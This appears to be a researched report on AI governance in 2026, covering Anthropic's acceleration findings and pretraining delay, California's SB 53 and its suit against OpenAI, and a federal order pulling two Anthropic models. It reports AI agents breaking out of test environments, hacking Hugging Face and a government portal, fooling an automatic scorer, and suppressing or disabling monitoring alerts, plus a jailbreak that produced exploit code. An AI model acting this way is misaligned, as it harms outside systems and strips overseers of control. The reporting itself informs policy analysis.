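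On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

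These figures are very close to the threshold but do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. The baselines also differ. METR compared Anthropic with its own recent record, while the policy uses AI progress from 2018 to 2024. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Its index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks.

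Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On November 10, Anthropic agreed in an amended filing for its stock market listing, but on different grounds. Its threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration, and Anthropic said it based its judgement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on observations of current models.

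METR also reviewed the August report, with access to a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. The acceleration is clearest in models Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Without the newest of these models, the estimate was about 1.7.

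### What the threshold set in motion

Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under version 3, the company's plan for this level is to do ambitious research on security, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, regularly test its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend), and produce externally reviewed risk reports. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, seven months before it declared the threshold met.

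The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. They call for a strong argument that neither the best-resourced states nor any insider, including the company's chief executive, could steal a model or turn it to catastrophic use. Anthropic could cross the threshold without meeting this standard and still comply with its policy.

Anthropic did slow down in one respect. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. Unlike OpenAI's pauses in August and September, the delay did not follow an incident. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the improvements were not good enough by January.

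Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's listing documents of October 26 already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The delay was listed under risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. It was therefore not a response to Anthropic's announcement on November 10 that the threshold had been met, and may not have been a response to the threshold itself. Tech Trenches also observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its improvements are good enough. Its products were not delayed by the same amount, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but it is holding back the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve.

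Anthropic took other steps that may matter as much. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable successors. The wait gives human researchers time to study the model. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

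Safety and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. This can be hard to decide because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as alignment research, but it would also make the model more useful.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Axios' *First look* (2026) had reported in July that the nonprofit argued for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. That position gives it reason to find six weeks inadequate, but such a small estimate is not hard to explain.

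The delay affects one stage of training at one company. Anthropic's researchers continue their smaller-scale work, so the run that starts in January can use whatever they discover in the meantime. Anthropic can also move the computers and staff intended for pretraining to other work, such as improving existing models. Competitors can continue as before, and if one of them would have reached a dangerous capability first anyway, delaying Anthropic does not postpone it.

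A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the effect can shrink. If continued research and other uses of the computers make up for 80% of the lost time, Anthropic falls about eight days behind its own schedule instead of 42. If Anthropic also had a one-in-three chance of being first, the average postponement is a third of eight days, or a little under three. If Anthropic were certain to be first and nothing made up for the lost time, the postponement would be the full 42 days.

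The estimate leaves out some of what the delay might achieve. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon. The delay also hurts Anthropic more than one would expect from two or three days. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose customers if it loses eight days to a close competitor, even if that hardly changes when the world gets a dangerous model.

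### Why neither company wants to wait alone

Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are each about to train a more dangerous model. Each can wait until its safeguards are ready or go ahead at once. The table lists each outcome's value, first to Alder and then to Birch. Higher numbers are better.

| | Birch waits | Birch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alder goes ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

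The best outcome for both companies is that both wait, because the models are safer and neither company falls behind. The worst outcome for Alder is to wait alone, since Birch takes its customers and the dangerous model arrives anyway. If Alder expects Birch to go ahead, its payoff is 2 if it goes ahead too and 0 if it waits. The same is true for Birch. Two companies that both want to wait can therefore both go ahead because neither trusts the other to wait.

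The payoffs also determine how much Alder must trust Birch. Let p be the probability that Birch waits. On average, waiting is worth 4p to Alder and going ahead is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so waiting is better only if p is above two-thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more competitors. If Alder had five rivals, each 90% likely to wait independently of the others, the chance that all five would wait would be only 59%. That is below two-thirds, so if a single company going ahead is enough to spoil the benefit, Alder should not wait.

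In this example, better information can solve the problem. An inspector trusted by both companies could confirm that each is waiting, and neither would then have a reason to go ahead. Anthropic assumes a situation like this one when it promises to follow the stricter recommendations if its competitors do.

But a company may prefer to get ahead of a competitor that is waiting. Suppose this outcome is worth 5 to Alder instead of 3. Going ahead is then better for Alder whatever Birch does, and an inspector's assurance that Birch is waiting only raises the number of points Alder expects from it. A penalty can still make waiting the better choice. If the law took 3 points from any company that went ahead, Alder would get 2 for going ahead while Birch waited and 4 for waiting too. If Birch went ahead, Alder would get −1 for following and 0 for waiting.

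It is hard to tell which version describes the real companies, because companies in either situation would have reason to praise a joint slowdown and keep working until it began. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the call.

Anthropic delayed its next model on its own, so it is possible for a company to wait alone. Amodei has also said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But the recent delay may not have worried investors much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

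### Insiders who ask for binding rules

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to the government, rather than only to their own employers, because it alone could make every American company slow down at once. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough, though it does not prove that the danger is as great as they fear.

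Amodei has come to a similar view. Anthropic had long favoured laws that only required companies to disclose what they were doing. In June it proposed that independent experts test the most capable models and that a government agency have the power to block them. By November, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

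Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the legislation Amodei outlined in that essay. Frontier companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model, start using it internally, and release it. Regulators could block any of these steps. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. The government could also stop models above certain capability levels if safety had not kept up, though Amodei did not specify them. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules, and states could pass stricter laws.

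Amodei's most novel proposal is a compulsory version of the 14-day wait. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic finished training three new models in about four months this year. At that rate, if each model were enough of an advance to trigger the wait, a company that waited 90 days would often have to do its research with a model two generations old. The rule would slow development far more than the 14-day wait does, and it would also apply to competitors.

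Critics object to the proposals from opposite directions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, responded that Congress should outlaw systems too powerful for people to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025) rejected that charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* and judged that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their warnings.

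A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it. The usual worry about regulatory capture is that large firms can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. Anthropic's June proposal largely avoids this by exempting small start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

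A waiting period for everyone could also benefit a leading company by making it harder for competitors to overtake it. Anthropic would also find it easier than most companies to comply with rules modelled on its own practices. Congress could reduce that advantage by having an independent agency write the detailed standards. Amodei would leave the capability thresholds to such an agency, which weakens the charge of regulatory capture but makes the agency's independence very important.

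### What METR may see and what it may publish

Inspectors could help companies trust one another, and Anthropic has given them more access than most companies have. For the November assessment, METR's researchers examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal analyses. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

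In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report. Mowshowitz quotes METR's statement that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still describe its access and disclose whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier pilot with four companies, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where marked in the text.

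Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If METR published exactly how Anthropic had doubled its pace, competitors could indeed copy the methods and increase the risk that the assessment was meant to reveal. But the same reasoning would let a company hide embarrassing evidence, and readers have only METR's word that this did not happen. A government agency with the right to see the full text could check for this without publishing the methods.

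Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR staff now have access similar to an employee's. The company compares their position to that of examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports and can demand only narrow redactions. These terms are considerably better than those of the November assessment. Mowshowitz doubts that evaluators at any of the companies get everything an employee would, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

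METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. It also criticises the companies it evaluates, as its reviews in May and November show. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. But METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and although it can publish its findings, it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. A bank, by contrast, cannot send its examiner away after a bad report, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change.

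### A rule its author can rewrite

The best argument for voluntary policies is that companies can adopt them before anyone knows how to write a good law. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared them to the early version of a product, which a company releases with known flaws and then improves. A mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggested that critics focus less on the policies' lack of rigour and more on whether companies keep revising them and resolve their open questions.

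Anthropic published eight versions of its policy in 32 months, while the EU's rules on human oversight, proposed in 2021, still do not apply. The people who wrote those versions knew what the models could do and which tests worked. Several changes strengthened the policy, such as regular risk reports and the Trust's right to request an outside review. Other companies adopted their own frameworks, and legislators in California and elsewhere could draw on existing practice when they began to require such frameworks.

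The number of revisions does not show whether a policy is improving, however, because the change that gave the Trust more power and the change that removed the pause each count as one. Engineers should be able to quickly replace a test they find misleading. It is much less clear that a company should be able to remove an obligation just as quickly when it becomes expensive, because an obligation to pause matters only when pausing is expensive.

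A company could let its staff update tests at any time but require the Trust's consent, or six months' public notice, before weakening a safeguard or removing a duty to stop. This would keep most of the speed that Karnofsky values, but it would make the company less able to respond if a reckless competitor caught up, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped the pause. The company could also still repeal the notice requirement, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

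Investors already have stronger protection than this. Anthropic can change its safety policy whenever it likes, but it disclosed both the delay and the crossing of the threshold in documents for its stock market listing, where securities law can make it liable for false or misleading statements.

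## California's frontier AI law and its suit against OpenAI

California has tried to make safety policies enforceable by the public as well as by investors. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines for developers that don't follow their own. About six months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and similar incidents, but he used two much older laws.

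### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. He then set up a working group, and its report became the basis for SB 53. The legislature removed a requirement for independent safety audits from SB 53 before passing it.

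The law applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers also have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but the law sets fines only for large developers.

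SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

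The law does not specify what any of these approaches should be. The developer must review the framework every year and can change it at any time without permission, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework promised to pause training, as Anthropic's policy once did, could remove that promise and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on it, and a large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. A model used only within the company needs no such report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

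Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
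- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking SB 53. If an employee shows that making such a report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

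These protections may be the most useful part of the law because they let insiders tell people outside a company what is happening there. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were moving through its research network, but no government official did. An engineer who thought the run should stop could have gone to the attorney general only with good reason to fear a catastrophe or to think that OpenAI was breaking SB 53.

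A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false statement about its risks, or does not follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### Mostly steps, and the results a company chooses

Nearly all of SB 53's requirements are procedural steps, such as writing, publishing, reviewing or reporting something. The law does not ban developers from releasing a dangerous model or require them to pass a test. If a model causes a disaster, the developer must report it, but the disaster is not in itself a violation.

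Two duties come closer to requiring a result. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so what they publish about it has to be true, or at least honest and reasonable. They must also keep the promises in their frameworks. If a developer promises to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission, letting such a test continue would be a violation. But if the developer promises only to "consider" stopping, a short meeting on the question would be enough to comply, even if the test then continued.

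OpenAI probably did not have to report the July attack under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category is harder to rule out, but the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. Even if the attack had qualified, the 15-day reporting deadline would have run from July 20, when OpenAI discovered it, so a report on August 4 would have been on time. The law sets no standard for how quickly a company must notice an incident, and a developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

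The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more demanding than SB 53. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories also write a safety framework, but they must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold a model back if it exceeds that level. This comes closer to requiring a result than anything in SB 53, although each company still sets its own acceptable level. Signatories submit the framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, which can question them about both. They have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its kind, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act, whose requirements the code spells out, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The code covers models that companies put on the European market, so a research model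 that OpenAI never meant to release may fall outside it.

### The case against OpenAI

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could hack and did not always follow instructions, yet removed their safeguards, tested them in an environment they could break out of, and then ignored or missed signs that they had broken out. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

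Much of this matches what OpenAI has published about the warnings in May and June and the monitors that did not cover these tests. The two sides disagree mainly about what the facts mean. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot" for the world, while Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public its testing was strictly controlled when it was not.

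OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI defined loss of control or how many tests it ran. Some cases may have been as minor as an agent opening a web page it should not have. Eighty cases in a thousand runs would be about the rate the UK AI Security Institute saw, while 80 in a million would be far lower.

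At least one of the other cases was more serious. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier intrusion would make the later attack look more foreseeable, but only if OpenAI knew about it at the time. News of it came out only in September. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) cites the complaint as saying that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This fits SB 53's deception category better than the July attack does.

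California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The state alleges in its complaint that the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages sent to outsiders, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

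### Why the state used older laws

California brings one claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance. It brings no claim under SB 53, and the complaint's introduction does not mention that law. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice. The introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but as evidence that the company misled the public, not as a violation of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework.

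SB 53 is poorly suited to this case because it concerns catastrophes, and an agent that steals private code from a company or data from a health portal falls well short of causing one. To show that OpenAI violated its framework, California would have to identify a specific promise the company broke, and a carefully written framework may contain few. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can instead cite any public statement about safety that was likely to mislead people, including those OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect.

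The older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaching its rules on frameworks and reports. In its suit, California is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI, which Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI never sold. The legislature left this route open by specifying in SB 53 that its duties do not limit remedies under existing law.

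Most other states have no law on frontier AI, which makes older laws appealing to them. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general believes that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws.

Old, general laws such as public nuisance are less predictable, though. A public nuisance is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that fouls a town's air. Judges weigh the harm against the social value of the activity. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

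Courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, and they eventually paid $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the law to a maker of opioid painkillers. OpenAI can argue that the harm at Hugging Face is over and that it has since fixed its safeguards. California would then need to show a continuing danger, and the research model that reached the internet in September may be evidence of one.

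### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

The factual part of the reply is largely right. Agents at Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute have all taken actions nobody authorised, which weakens Bonta's claim that the attack resulted from OpenAI's culture in particular. Culture may still explain why this attack went so far, since OpenAI let its test continue after the alert in June.

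The reply is weaker as a legal defence. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios could not receive the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. The court held the tugs' owner responsible, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A judge deciding whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable would face a similar question, although that case did not concern nuisance or unfair competition. OpenAI's argument may even help California, since OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

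In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the false tip to the Philadelphia police, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Private groups can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53.

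### Ten minutes of revenue

California seeks $2,500 for each violation it proves from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune relayed in December. That is about $95,000 a minute. The table shows how long OpenAI would need to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty, under different assumptions about what a court counts as a violation.

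| Violations | Maximum penalty | OpenAI's revenue over |
|---|---|---|
| One under SB 53 | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| 80 under SB 53 | $80 million | 14 hours |
| 80 under the Unfair Competition Law, both defendants | $400,000 | 4 minutes |
| One million under the Unfair Competition Law, both defendants | $5 billion | 5 weeks |

The outcome in the last row is possible because a court can count each misleading message to the public as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual brochures and other communications. That amount is a little over two days of OpenAI's revenue. A judge can set the penalty well below $2,500 per violation, and in the Johnson & Johnson case it was $1,250. If the court counts only the 80 incidents,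 the penalty will be negligible for OpenAI.

A court order could therefore matter much more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may never get that account if the case settles before trial.

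A court order to monitor agents would be another prescribed procedure, but unlike under SB 53, a judge would set the terms instead of OpenAI and could punish the company for disobeying. Judges know little about securing a test environment, so the order might copy what OpenAI already does. Even then, OpenAI would need the judge's consent to drop practices it can now drop on its own, such as its rule that responders must pause a run unless they can quickly show the alert is false.

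### Compliance on paper

The general objection to laws like SB 53 is that a company can satisfy them without becoming safer. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that something similar happened with American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These showed attention to the law whether or not they changed who got hired or promoted, which is why researchers call this symbolic compliance.

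Courts made the problem worse. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined about a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly treated such policies and procedures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether they worked. Something similar could happen with AI. SB 53 leaves the content of a framework to the developer, and a company in court after an accident could present its long, detailed framework as proof that it had been careful.

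A bill in Illinois would write this kind of deference into law. Crooks and Liars' *OpenAI Wants IL Bill That Would Exempt Them From Most Damages* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The shield would apply if the developer did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety, security and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April. Under the bill, victims of a disaster caused by ordinary carelessness would have no claim against a developer that had published its reports, whereas SB 53 leaves such claims intact.

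Independent audits, which the legislature removed from SB 53, would help only if auditors checked the right things. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, because the work is hard to judge and the system leaves records. Organisations then learn to produce good records. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's response on June 27 would have found nothing wrong by checking whether staff had answered each alert. To find the mistake, the auditor would have had to judge whether the advice to let the run continue was sound.

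But some procedures do change outcomes. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly compared the methods that 708 American workplaces used to promote women and minorities. Diversity training had little effect on who became a manager, while making a particular person or committee responsible for progress worked better. The effect of a process therefore depends heavily on its details, most of which SB 53 leaves to the developer.

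### Promises as evidence

Defenders of SB 53 can answer that published commitments let others hold a company to account. California's suit supports this, because its deception claim depends on comparing what OpenAI said about monitoring and secure testing with what happened in July. A company that had said nothing would have been harder to sue. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their commitments and explain any important change to them, so employees, journalists and competitors can see when a company drops a promise.

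The record helps more when the promises are precise. A promise such as "We monitor our models robustly" is almost impossible to disprove. A promise that a person will look at every severe alert within 30 minutes is easy to check, but each missed deadline could cost the company up to $1 million, so its lawyers will prefer the vaguer version. The legislature could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to include specific commitments, such as a time limit for investigating alerts. It could also lower the threshold for incident reports to cover any intrusion into someone else's computers. Under that rule, the state would have learned of the Australian case from OpenAI's own report, without a subpoena.

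Someone also has to compare the company's promises with its conduct, which outsiders can seldom see. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents, but the summary will be anonymized and cover only incidents that meet the law's high threshold. Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it evidently does not expect to learn everything from OpenAI.

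Strict liability would instead make a developer pay for the harm its models cause, however careful it had been. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for treating advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous even when everyone takes care. A jury would not have to decide what reasonable testing looks like, and the developer could not use its framework as a defence. The developer would have a reason to find safeguards that work, because only those would reduce what it had to pay.

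Strict liability would have cost OpenAI little in July, because most of what its agents took was of little value to anyone else. It would also be a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Like California's suit, it takes effect only after the harm. Bonta sued four months after Hugging Face shut the agents out, and in those four months another OpenAI model reached the internet.

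## The US order to withdraw two Anthropic models

The federal government acted much faster than California. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, switching the models off for every customer that night. They became available again on July 1.

### A day from warning to shutdown

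Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks.

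Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which retells a Politico report, Amazon's chief executive raised the problem with the administration on Thursday, June 11. On Friday, senior officials held three calls with Dario Amodei and tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei argued that they had misunderstood a narrow problem.

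The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, Eastern time. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. It received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59. For this user at least, access ended a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived.

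The order covered only foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

9to5Mac reported that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and new ones ran on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or another model the user had chosen. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch to a different model. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their systems lost more, because they had no equal substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies.

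### Remote access as an export

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. The Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence. It does this fairly regularly for semiconductors bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never sent a letter covering every foreign national in the world.

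Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The stated concern was that the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, as teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. But Lutnick did not explain why these two models posed that risk, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

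The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as not an export, so long as the user received no code or technology. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review's blog notes.

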